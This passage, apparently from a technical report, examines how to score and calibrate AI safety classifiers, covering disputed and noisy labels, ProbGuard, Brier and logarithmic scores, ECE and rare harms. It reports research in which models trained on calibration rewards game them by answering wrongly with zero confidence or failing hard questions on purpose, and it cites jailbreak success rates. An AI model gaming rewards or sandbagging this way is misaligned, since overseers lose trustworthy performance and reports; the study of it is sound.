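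Some researchers have moved away from proper scores for disputed labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to predict how people's judgments of irony, sarcasm and similar matters divide. The organizers replaced the logarithmic score with distance measures, including the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between forecast and vote shares. They cite earlier work showing that the logarithmic score behaves counterintuitively on such data. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, gives a concrete reason. Some of its models predict how many of three annotators will object, so the forecast share can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1. If a model predicts 0 and one annotator objects, the logarithmic score depends entirely on the small number that the evaluator substitutes for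 zero.

The Manhattan distance stays finite, but it has the same flaw as absolute error because its best forecast is the median of the possible shares of sampled raters who object, not the average. If 40% of the pool would object and the operator asks three raters, the forecast with the lowest expected distance is one third instead of 0.40. The soft Brier score also stays finite, and its best forecast is 0.40.

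### What a disagreement can mean

Whether a forecast should be scored against the share of raters' votes depends on why the raters disagree. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes: raters misunderstand the task, the policy is ambiguous, or people hold different values. To tell these apart, they trained a simple model on each rater's labels to express that rater's unwritten policy as readable rules, and compared it with a model of the expert labels.

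The DICES conversations include examples of all three causes. Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe whenever the user was offensive, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing, which the policy neither clearly allowed nor forbade. Judgments also differed between groups of raters. In one conversation, the chatbot's reply could be read as medical advice to drink tea for a cough, and college-educated raters judged it unsafe while raters with a high school education or less judged it safe.

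Each cause of disagreement calls for a different target. If 20% of raters misread the task, their votes are errors, and a classifier that forecasts them accurately has learned the wrong target. If the policy is ambiguous, rewriting it will change the true probabilities, and old scores will no longer apply. The share of votes is plausibly the truth only when people disagree about values. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) similarly distinguishes learning from noisy labels, where there is one correct answer, from problems in which the distribution of votes "is itself the target." In practice the causes mix, and Oesterling and colleagues point out that clarifying an ambiguous rule often means choosing between values.

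Replacing people with language models does not eliminate disagreement over labels. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label answers about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. High overall agreement can also be misleading when few items are harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a language model all gave the same label to 948 of 1,050 pairs of prompts and replies, or 90%. But one person marked only 103 pairs as harmful, while the other marked 161 and the model 163. The three thus disagreed on 102 pairs, about as many as the first person marked as harmful.

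The policy can change the outcome even if every rater agrees about what a message contains. Ding and colleagues built a test set, FlexBench, graded by the same five levels of severity as their guard's risk score. A strict policy allows only benign items, and the moderate and loose policies each allow one level more than the last. Since half the items are benign and the other levels are equally common, 50% of the set is harmful under the strict policy, 37.5% under the moderate one and 25% under the loose one. Probabilities that are right for one policy will therefore be wrong for the others. Even with a new threshold chosen for each policy, the F1 of one guard, Qwen3Guard, was still 19.2% lower on prompts under the loose policy than under the strict one.

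### How random label errors shift the best forecast

Now suppose that there is a correct answer and the labels sometimes get it wrong. Let *r* be the true probability of harm, *a* the chance that a harmless message gets a harmful label, and *b* the chance that a harmful message gets a harmless label. The probability of seeing a harmful label is then

*r*′ = *r*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *r*)*a* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*r*

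A strictly proper score rewards the classifier for forecasting the label it will face, so the best forecast is *r*′, not *r*.

When harm is common, small error rates hardly matter. With 1% errors in both directions, a true probability of 0.40 becomes 0.402. When harm is rare, they can dominate. If one message in a thousand is harmful, the best-scoring forecast is

0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.01098

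or about 1.1%, eleven times the truth. About 91% of the harmful labels in such a test set are mistakes. A classifier that correctly reports 0.1% has an expected logarithmic score of 0.077, and one that reports 1.1% has 0.060, so the operator would choose the one with the wrong probabilities. If the operator also acts on any message with at least a 1% chance of severe harm, the filter would then act on an average harmless message.

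Real labels may have an error rate much higher than 1%. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabeled prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset that developers use to train and test guards. The new labels matched the old ones for 72.5% of the prompts, while 15.2% changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Some of these changes must be honest disagreements rather than errors, but they show how uncertain the labels in a standard dataset can be. A single error rate for the whole dataset would also be too simple, because changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts, which disguise what the user wants, than among other prompts (18.7% compared with 7.0%).

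### Correcting the score for label errors

If the error rates are known, an operator can correct the score. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, start from any strictly proper rule *S* and replace it with

score for a harmful label = ((1 − *a*) × *S*(*x*, harmful) − *b* × *S*(*x*, harmless)) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

score for a harmless label = ((1 − *b*) × *S*(*x*, harmless) − *a* × *S*(*x*, harmful)) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

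These formulas subtract the part of the score that wrong labels would contribute on average. If a message really is harmful, its label is correct with probability 1 − *b* and wrong with probability *b*. Averaging the two lines with these weights cancels the terms in *S*(*x*, harmless) and leaves *S*(*x*, harmful). The same happens for harmless messages. The expected corrected score therefore equals the expected score against the truth, and the best forecast is again 0.1%. The method fails only if *a* + *b* equals 1, when the labels carry no information.

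The correction removes the bias caused by label errors, but the errors still add random variation to the score. In the example with one harmful message in a thousand and 1% of labels wrong, the corrected Brier score for a forecast of 0.1% is 1.008 after a harmful label and −0.010 after a harmless one. The corrected score's variance is about eleven times that of the score with perfect labels, so an operator needs about eleven times as many messages for the same precision.

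The operator also has to know the error rates. Liu and Chen show how to estimate them without any correct answers if at least three people label each item. The estimate uses how often one label is "harmful", how often two labels for the same item both are, and how often three are. If the operator also knows whether more or less than half of the items are harmful, these frequencies determine both error rates and the prevalence of harm.

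Liu and Chen tested this on seven sets of human judgments. On one set of questions about state capitals, the estimated error rates were 45% and 22%, which matched the true rates. On judgments of skin lesions, the estimates were 13% and 29%, while the true rates were 29% and 43%.

Errors of that size would ruin the correction for rare harms. Even if the operator estimates the rate of false harmful labels at 0.9% when it is really 1%, the best-scoring forecast comes out at 0.2%, twice the true rate. The estimate also depends on raters making mistakes independently and equally often on every item. Their mistakes aren't independent if they all misread the instructions in the same way, and the higher relabeling rate for adversarial prompts suggests that error rates often differ between items. For a rare and severe category, it is more reliable to have experts recheck every harmful label and a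 random sample of the harmless ones.

### Graded targets from sampled replies

Uncertainty can come from the text as well as from the people who judge it. When a guard checks a reply that a chatbot is still writing, the same opening words can lead to a refusal or to dangerous instructions. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* likewise found that whether a prompt leads to a harmful reply depends on the model that answers it.

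Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, turned this uncertainty into a target for training and scoring. Their guard estimates the chance that an unfinished reply will end up unsafe. To obtain the target, they proceed as follows:

1. They let a chatbot write the first few tokens of its reply.
2. They have it continue from that point 16 separate times.
3. A second model, CalibEval, labels each completed reply as safe or unsafe.
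4. The share of unsafe replies becomes the target. If 4 of the 16 are unsafe, the target is 0.25.

At each step, ProbGuard receives an average of the chatbot's 50 most likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so it can also take account of likely words that the chatbot did not choose. It needs no access to the chatbot's internal state, so the same guard works with different chatbots. Huang and colleagues trained it with the logarithmic score against the sampled shares.

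The ProbGuard paper compares its method with 13 others on three chatbots and three datasets, after the first ten tokens. ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations of chatbot and dataset, between 0.0043 and 0.0690, and the lowest expected calibration error in eight. On average, its Brier score was 79.6% lower than that of the best competing method. These scores compare each forecast with the share of possible continuations that are unsafe, rather than with a single yes-or-no outcome, so they look much smaller than ordinary Brier scores would. The comparison also favors ProbGuard because most of the other guards estimate whether a text is unsafe, not how often its possible continuations would be.

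The target also contains errors. When estimated from 16 samples instead of 128, it was typically off by 0.07 in one of the nine combinations. The square of that error is 0.005, which suggests that sampling noise accounts for roughly a third of ProbGuard's Brier score of 0.0141 for that combination. More samples would reduce the noise.

More samples would not reduce the judge's errors. Hugging Face's *CalibEval* describes the judge, CalibEval, as a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa-large that by default labels a reply unsafe when it assigns that label a probability of at least 0.5. On one dataset it caught 94.4% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the safe ones. If those rates hold for the sampled replies, the formula for label errors gives an average target of 5.8% when no continuation is unsafe and 7.6% when 2% of them are. ProbGuard's "true probability" is therefore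 the chance that CalibEval will label a continuation unsafe. Since the same judge supplied the targets for the test, a low Brier score does not show that ProbGuard accurately predicts the chance that a continuation is actually unsafe.

Huang and colleagues also used ProbGuard to stop replies early. Across six kinds of jailbreak attack on the chatbot Qwen3-8B, at most 1% of attempts succeeded when ProbGuard checked the first ten tokens, compared with 24% to 62% without a defense. These tests used only harmful requests, so they do not measure how often ProbGuard would cut off a harmless answer. The researchers chose the threshold that maximized F1 on separate data, without weighing how harmful each type of error would be. This result therefore depends more on how well ProbGuard ranks replies than on whether its probabilities are accurate.

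## Separating calibration from the ability to tell cases apart

A safety classifier can rank messages well and still state the wrong probabilities. If it gives every harmful message 0.30 and every harmless one 0.20, the ranking is perfect but the probabilities are far off. A classifier's probabilities can also match observed frequencies but hardly differ from one message to the next. An average Brier or logarithmic score combines both faults in one number. Separating them helps because an operator can often correct the probabilities after training, while a classifier that cannot tell messages apart needs better information or a better model.

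### Splitting the score in two

Suppose a classifier gives several messages the same probability of harm, *x*, and a share *f* of them turn out to be harmful. Their average binary Brier score is

*f*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *f*)*x*² = (*x* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*)

The earlier proof that the Brier score is strictly proper uses the same algebra, with the true probability in place of the observed frequency. The squared gap is the calibration loss. The other term, the refinement loss, does not depend on *x*. It is zero when the group is all harmful or all harmless, and highest when the group is half and half. Averaging each term over all the groups, weighted by size, splits the score for a whole test set into calibration loss and refinement loss.

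Take ten messages, four of them harmful. The classifier gives five messages a probability of 0.10 and the other five 0.90.

| Stated probability | Messages | Harmful | Observed frequency | Brier score | Calibration loss | Refinement loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| **All** | **10** | **4** | **0.40** | **0.25** | **0.05** | **0.20** |

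The refinement loss falls as the classifier sorts messages better. To see this, let *o* be the prevalence in the test set, here 0.40. The group frequencies average to *o*, so their squares average to *o*² plus the average of (*f* − *o*)². This gives

refinement loss = *o*(1 − *o*) − average of (*f* − *o*)²

In the example, that is 0.24 − 0.04. The 0.24 depends only on the test messages. The 0.04, which weather researchers call resolution, grows as the groups' frequencies move away from the prevalence. Allan Murphy published this three-part version of the Brier score in 1973.

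A classifier that gives every message a probability of 0.40 is perfectly calibrated, since 40% of the messages are harmful, but it cannot help a filter choose which ones to block. Its Brier score is 0.24, slightly better than the 0.25 of the classifier that does distinguish messages. The split shows why an operator should still prefer the one that scores 0.25. Replacing its 0.10 with 0.20 and its 0.90 with 0.60 would remove the calibration loss and lower its score to 0.20, while replacing the constant 0.40 with another number would still give every message the same probability.

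Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score splits this way for any finite number of classes. The split groups messages that received the same forecast. Each group's average score equals the forecast's expected score if the group's observed frequencies were the true probabilities. This expected score is the entropy of those frequencies, which is the refinement loss, plus the divergence between them and the forecast, which is the calibration loss. For the ten messages, the logarithmic score of 0.765 splits into 0.178 for calibration and 0.587 for refinement. Always stating 0.40 gives a better score of 0.673, so the logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence more than the Brier score does here.

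Suppose one classifier's forecasts are enough to imitate another's, for example by rounding them. The first classifier is then at least as well informed as the second, and Bröcker also showed that its refinement loss is no higher under any strictly proper score. When neither classifier's forecasts can be used to imitate the other's, the choice of score may determine which classifier appears to distinguish messages better.

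### Expected calibration error

Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE) instead of part of a proper score. The usual calculation has three steps:

1. Sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on.
2. In each bin, find the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, ignoring its sign.
3. Average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of messages.

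With one bin for each stated probability, the gaps for the ten messages are 0.10 and 0.30, so the ECE is 0.20. Always stating 0.40 gives an ECE of zero. A developer who kept the version with the lowest ECE would therefore keep one that cannot tell the messages apart. As *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) notes, ECE is not a proper scoring rule.

The ECE also depends on how the messages are binned. If a single bin holds all ten messages, the average forecast is 0.50, the frequency is 0.40 and the ECE drops to 0.10, because the understated and overstated probabilities partly cancel. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that binning can hide opposite errors in this way. Splitting a bin can never lower the ECE, and if the forecasts differed slightly and each message had its own bin, every observed frequency would be 0 or 1 and the ECE would be about 0.34.

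In practice the differences can be smaller. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computed the ECE of Laya, an open model that returns typed answers as Jev does, under five binning rules. The ECE ranged from 0.133 with five equally wide bins to 0.156 with 20. Two ways of correcting the probabilities ranked in the same order under all five rules, and both gave a lower ECE than the original probabilities. The ranking of methods may therefore stay the same when the bins change, but ECEs from papers that used different bins are hard to compare.

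Small samples can also make a calibrated classifier look miscalibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives five messages a probability of 0.20 and five others 0.60. The number of harmful messages in each group varies by chance, and because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, any chance difference raises it above zero. Its expected value is about 0.15 for these ten messages, but about 0.016 for 1,000 messages split the same way. In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) found the same effect with 400 simulated cases, where ECE indicated a small calibration problem in forecasts built to be perfectly calibrated.

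A calibration loss computed from the same groups has this bias too. For the perfectly calibrated classifier with ten messages, the expected calibration loss is 0.04, so the 0.05 in the table would not be evidence of miscalibration in a real test. The total Brier score is unaffected, because the refinement loss is too low by the same amount.

Some newer estimators avoid bins. *V-ECE* (2026) fits a function that corrects the forecasts and uses it to estimate whether each one is too high or too low. Its estimate of the average absolute gap is unbiased as long as the function gets every direction right, even if it gets the size of the errors wrong.

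### Repairing the probabilities with one number

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that a very simple repair, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. The developer divides all of a classifier's logits by one positive number *T*, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

*q*(*y*) = exp(*z*(*y*)/*T*) / the sum of exp(*z*(*j*)/*T*) over all classes *j*

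Here *z*(*y*) is the logit for class *y*. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. The developer chooses the *T* that gives the lowest average logarithmic score on labeled messages. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes the fit as a convex problem, so a search cannot get stuck at a value that is only locally best. Ferrer and Ramos advise against fitting *T* on the messages used to train the classifier, because an overfitted model looks well calibrated on those.

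Dividing all logits by the same positive number keeps each message's classes in the same order, so its most likely class does not change. With only "safe" and "unsafe", messages also keep their order by probability of harm, so the refinement loss does not change. With more classes, two messages can swap places when ranked by probability of violence, for example, because that probability also depends on the other classes' logits.

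The classifier assigns 0.90 to its more likely label for each of the ten messages, and that label is right for seven of them. The logarithmic score is therefore lowest when that probability is reduced to 0.70, which takes a temperature of about 2.6. The stated probabilities of harm then become 0.30 and 0.70, the calibration loss falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and the Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.21.

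The Brier score does not fall all the way to 0.20 because the repair adjusts only one number, which cannot correct every error. The observed frequencies are 0.20 and 0.60, so both new probabilities are too high by 0.10. This matters to an operator who blocks at 0.25. Before the repair, the filter allowed the five messages marked 0.10, which was sensible for a group in which 20% are harmful. After the repair, it blocks all ten messages. A threshold of 0.25 is justified when a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. With errors weighted that way, the filter's total error rises by 20%, even though the Brier score improves.

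Ferrer and Ramos prefer a repair that also adds an adjustable constant to each class's score. In the example, this could produce 0.20 and 0.60 exactly. When they simulated ten-class forecasts that assumed the wrong share of cases in each class, temperature scaling failed to reveal how serious the problem was. The prevalence of each class in use often differs from its prevalence in a filter's training data, so the extra constants are probably worth fitting if there are enough labeled messages.

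### Which probabilities are calibrated

With more than two classes, "well calibrated" can mean several things. The weakest is top-class calibration, which requires only that the most likely class be right as often as its probability implies. Most published ECE figures for such problems measure this. Suppose a classifier gives messages like the choke question a 0.60 probability of being safe, but swaps the next two probabilities, giving violence 0.09 and self-harm 0.25. "Safe" is right 60% of the time, so the top-class ECE is zero. But a filter that uses the self-harm probability to decide when to show a crisis line number would be using a figure nearly three times too high.

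Top-class ECE can miss a calibration error even for a yes-or-no question. After temperature scaling, the classifier in the ten-message example has 70% confidence in every label it picks and is right 70% of the time, so its top-class ECE is zero. But the ECE for its probability of harm is 0.10. Ferrer and Ramos point out that some papers unnecessarily use top-class ECE for two-class problems.

Per-category calibration is stricter. Among all messages given a self-harm probability of 0.25, a quarter must involve self-harm, and the same must hold for every other category and probability. This property matters for a filter with a separate threshold for each category, and it is the only one that applies to classifiers whose category scores do not form a single distribution.

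Calibration of the whole distribution is stricter still, because it requires all the frequencies to be right among messages that received the same complete forecast. Suppose a classifier with three classes uses four forecasts equally often:

| Stated: violence, hate, safe | Observed: violence, hate, safe |
|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 |
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 |
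| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |

Each category is calibrated on its own. For example, the two forecasts that give violence 0.20 have observed frequencies of 0.30 and 0.10, which average 0.20. But each complete forecast is wrong about how violence and hate compare. An operator who relied on the last forecast would treat the two as equally likely and send many violent messages to the wrong reviewers. The Brier score's calibration loss captures this error and is 0.02 for each forecast.

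Checking whole distributions by binning soon becomes impractical. With six classes, there are 3,003 possible forecasts even if every probability is a multiple of 0.1, and most would be assigned to too few messages to give a reliable frequency. The average Brier or logarithmic score needs no bins and takes the complete forecast into account.

### What to report

Ferrer and Ramos argue that calibration measures should not be used to compare classifiers or to judge whether one is good enough. They recommend using a proper score instead, divided by the score of a constant forecast equal to the prevalence. A ratio above 1 means the classifier's probabilities score worse than the constant forecast. In the ten-message example, the ratio is 0.25/0.24, or 1.04. On a fixed test set, the division does not change how classifiers rank.

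They would measure calibration only during development, to find out whether a repair is worthwhile. They fit a repair on separate data and see how much the proper score improves. If the repair is poor, the improvement understates the true calibration loss, but it is still the gain the developer would get from using that repair.

Two of their results support the argument. In the first, a system that judged whether two voice recordings came from the same speaker had a logarithmic score 1.97 times that of the constant forecast, where higher is worse. Recalibration reduced this ratio to 0.008, so nearly all of the loss was due to miscalibration. The system's ECE was only 0.086, so ECE alone would barely have revealed the problem. In the second, an image classifier with a ratio of 0.092, a fifth of it due to miscalibration, still gave better probabilities than a recalibrated competitor with a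 ratio of 0.101.

Supporters of ECE reply that it is easy to interpret. An ECE of 0.20 means that the stated probabilities are off by 20 percentage points on average. A calibration loss of 0.05 in squared units is harder to interpret, and a logarithmic loss is harder still. Ferrer and Ramos correctly object that ECE does not show how much the forecasts could improve, but an operator may first want to know how far to trust a stated probability of 0.25.

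Calibration also makes it possible to limit the share of harmful messages among those a filter allows, which a good overall score does not guarantee. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, show that if a classifier is perfectly calibrated and a filter allows only messages scored below 0.05, at most 5% of the allowed messages will be harmful. They also tested a guard that was excellent at ranking prompt-injection attempts but had an ECE of 0.474, so good ranking does not guarantee good calibration.

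There is a much stronger case for choosing between classifiers with a proper score than with ECE, because the constant forecast gets the best ECE in any test. Reporting the score with its calibration part helps readers both choose a classifier and correct its probabilities. ECE is a reasonable addition for readers who want a gap in percentage points, provided the report gives the bins and the number of messages. Listing the stated probability and observed frequency for each bin is better still, because it shows whether the classifier's probabilities are too high or too low.

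### Training with a proper score as the reward

Developers can also try to prevent miscalibration during training. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, for example, subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward for a correct answer. The researchers used this reward to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on trivia questions, some with necessary information removed, and tested the model on six other question sets.

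| Training | Accuracy, trivia | ECE, trivia | Brier, trivia | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets | Brier, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Reward for correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

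A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims 100% confidence would have an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37, the same as the model rewarded only for correctness. One that is right 62.1% of the time and always claims 62.1% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.235. A constant confidence of 62.1% could therefore have achieved most of the improvement in Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21, and the smaller remainder came from telling right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar questions, the ECE of 0.21 was less than half that of ordinary training but still large.

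The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without this step, its ECE on trivia rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the same step to the model trained only for correctness reduced that model's ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward improved calibration far more than the analysis did.

The reward for correctness is essential. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *p*, its expected reward from the Brier term alone is −*p*(1 − *p*). This reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, so a model can get the maximum reward by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models trained on the Brier or logarithmic score alone did this, and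 their accuracy fell almost to zero.

Adding the reward for correctness changes the expected total to *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², which always grows with *p*. But if the Brier term counts double, the total is negative whenever *p* is below one half, so the model scores higher by failing hard questions on purpose. In one test by Tan and colleagues, rewarding correctness alone gave 63% accuracy on easy questions and 21% on hard ones, while adding the doubled Brier term gave 53% and 10%. A guard that reports only its probability of harm cannot raise its score this way, because it cannot change whether the message is harmful.

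Asking for several answers at once has mixed effects on calibration. Puri and colleagues compared a model's confidence in its top answer when it was trained to give one answer or three. Training for three answers instead of one reduced ECE from 0.53 to 0.37 on programming tasks but raised it from 0.13 to 0.31 on the difficult trivia questions.

Most guards learn from labeled messages, so they may not need reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that when the correct label is known, a developer can minimize the proper score directly and reach the same optimum without the random variation from sampling answers. Reinforcement learning is the right tool when the developer sees only the result of the action taken. For example, after sending a message to one team, the developer learns whether that team was the right one, but if it wasn't, doesn't learn which team was.

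After a limited amount of training, a reward that on average reduces the Brier score can still give different results from ordinary training on labels. *SanSi* (2026) compared the two methods on a typed-decision model. The model trained with the reward had the lower ECE in all three pairs of runs, by 0.006 to 0.029. Its accuracy was 0.3 points higher in one pair and 0.3 and 0.9 points lower in the others.

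## What changes when harmful messages are rare

Suppose that one message in a thousand is harmful. A classifier that gives every message a zero probability of harm has a binary Brier score of 0.001, because its squared error is 1 on each harmful message and 0 on the rest. A classifier that gives every message the prevalence, 0.001, as its probability of harm scores 0.001 × 0.999, or 0.000999. Both scores are close to zero, the perfect score. But neither classifier can distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones, so a raw score near zero means very little at this prevalence.

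### Skill relative to the prevalence forecast

Measured against the prevalence forecast, a classifier's skill score is

skill = 1 − (classifier's average score) / (prevalence forecast's average score)

The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for the prevalence forecast and negative for any forecast that scores worse than the prevalence forecast. It equals one minus the ratio that Ferrer and Ramos recommend.

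In a hypothetical set of one million messages, 1,000 are harmful. A "narrow" classifier gives 2,000 of the messages a probability of 0.40, and 800 of those are harmful. It gives the other 998,000 a probability of about 0.0002, and 200 of those are harmful. Its probabilities match the observed frequencies, its Brier score is 0.00068, and its skill is 0.32.

*One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) shows that a calibrated classifier's Brier skill equals the average probability it gives to harmful messages minus the average it gives to harmless ones. For the narrow classifier, these averages are 0.320 and 0.001. This classifier has found 80% of the harm in 0.2% of the traffic, so a skill of 0.32 is better than it may sound. Its skill under the logarithmic score is 0.59, so skill figures based on different scoring rules are not comparable.

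A proper scoring rule remains proper when it is divided by a fixed reference score, but not when the result is turned into a pass mark. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) points out that a forecaster's bonus must be proportional to a proper score, "rather than being triggered by its exceeding some threshold." If an operator buys only classifiers with a skill above 0.30, a developer who expects to score 0.25 has a reason to exaggerate the probabilities in the hope that chance lifts the test score above 0.30.

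### Reporting each category separately

One harm category can be as rare compared with another as harmful messages are compared with safe ones. Suppose 1% of messages are violent and 0.01% ask for help with weapons. A classifier that always predicts each category's prevalence has a Brier score of 0.0099 for violence and 0.0001 for weapons. Halving the violence score improves the sum of the two scores by about 0.005, while perfect forecasts for weapons improve it by only 0.0001.

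*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives a similar example with 50 questions that have a base rate of 50% and 50 that have a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but does no better than the base rate on the common ones has an average Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster with no skill on the rare events can beat that by lowering their average score on the common ones from 0.25 to 0.20.

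Developers often try to give rare categories equal weight by computing a measure for each category and then averaging. This works for F1 but not for the Brier score. Prati and Johari (2026) prove in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that the average Brier score equals the pooled score, because every category covers the same messages. An operator has to report the categories separately or average their skill scores instead.

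Prati and Johari also split each category's Brier score into the average squared error on messages that belong to the category and the average on messages that don't. Neither part changes if only the prevalence changes. For the narrow classifier, the average squared error is 0.488 on harmful messages and 0.0002 on harmless ones. Weighting these by 0.001 and 0.999 gives the overall score of 0.00068, nearly three quarters of which comes from harmful messages. Neither part is a proper score on its own, since always forecasting 1 gives a perfect result on harmful messages.

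The number of harmful messages that get through in each category depends on the category's prevalence as well as its error rate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the rate at which chatbots fail to refuse harmful requests in each category by that category's share of WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The same calculation works for a filter. If it misses 10% of weapons requests and 1% of violent messages, then at the prevalences above, ten weapons requests and 100 violent messages per million get through. The operator can then decide whether the ten weapons requests matter more than the 100 violent messages.

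### How many harmful messages a test needs

When 0.1% of messages are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a sample of 10,000 contains about ten. To measure an 80% catch rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, an operator needs about 250 harmful messages, which requires a random sample of about 250,000.

Average scores are just as uncertain. On 10,000 random messages, the expected gap in Brier score between the narrow classifier and the prevalence forecast is only 1.7 times its standard error, so this test could easily fail to show that the classifier is better than a constant forecast. With the logarithmic score, the expected gap is 2.7 times its standard error.

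Because labeling so many harmless messages is expensive, researchers sometimes label only the ones that a classifier flags. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran several guards on 3,000 random prompts from Polish chatbot users and had people label each prompt that at least one guard flagged. The smaller of their two current models flagged about 85 prompts, of which 78% were harmful. With so few flags, the 95% margin of error on that percentage is about nine points. Nobody labeled the prompts that no guard flagged, so the number of harmful prompts among them is unknown, and Wróbel and colleagues could not report catch rates or compute a Brier score.

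An operator can account for the unflagged messages by labeling a random share of them and giving each one more weight. With the narrow classifier, the operator might label all 2,000 high-scoring messages and a random one in a hundred of the rest, counting each message in the second group 100 times. This requires about 12,000 labels instead of a million, and the estimated average score is right in expectation. But the sample would contain only about two of the 200 missed messages, so the estimated number of misses would typically be off by about 140. Sampling more heavily among the unflagged messages with the highest probabilities would help if the misses are concentrated there.

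### Which thresholds a score emphasizes

Even with plenty of data, a score can give the wrong weights to different kinds of error. Suppose a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms. Then the right threshold for flagging a message is 1/51, or about 0.02.

To see how much a score depends on decisions near that threshold, recall the single-threshold penalties, which are 1 − *t* for a miss and *t* for a false alarm. A harmless message with forecast *x* causes a false alarm at every threshold up to *x*. A harmful one causes a miss at every threshold above *x*. If *v*(*t*) is the weight on threshold *t*, adding up the penalties gives

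score for a harmless message = ∫ *t* *v*(*t*) d*t*, from 0 to *x*

score for a harmful message = ∫ (1 − *t*) *v*(*t*) d*t*, from *x* to 1

A constant weight of 2 gives *x*² and (1 − *x*)², the binary Brier score, as Sharma (2026) notes in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the formula to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966, before Schervish's 1989 paper. Andreas Buja, Werner Stuetzle and Yi Shen showed in 2005 how to choose the weights to suit a particular threshold.

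The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so only 2% of its weight is on thresholds below 0.02. Half is on thresholds above 0.50, which suit operators who consider a false alarm worse than a miss. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) reports repeated concern in finance and economics that proper scores "may underweight tail behaviour".

The effect can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. The figures here compare the narrow classifier with a "broad" one that gives a moderate probability to more messages. Both are calibrated, and the figures are for the same million messages.

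| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with the higher probability | 2,000 at 0.40 | 6,400 at 0.15 |
| Harmful messages among them | 800 | 960 |
| Harmful messages among the rest | 200 | 40 |
| Brier score | 0.00068 | 0.00086 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.00325 | 0.00315 |
| Cost of errors if a miss costs 50 false alarms | 11,200 | 7,440 |

With a threshold of 0.02, both filters block every message in the higher group. The broad classifier raises 4,240 more false alarms but misses 160 fewer harmful messages, so it is the better choice whenever one miss does more harm than 26.5 false alarms. The narrow classifier has the better Brier score, but the broad one has a slightly better logarithmic score because that score gives more weight to low thresholds.

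The logarithmic score's weight, 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), grows without limit as the threshold *t* approaches 0 or 1. Because the total weight is infinite, we can't give a range of thresholds a definite share of it, but we can compare ranges with one another. The range from 0.001 to 0.02 has about 39% as much weight as the range from 0.02 to 0.98, compared with 2% for the Brier score. But the logarithmic score treats harm and safety symmetrically, so it gives the same extra weight to thresholds near 1, which hardly any safety filter uses.

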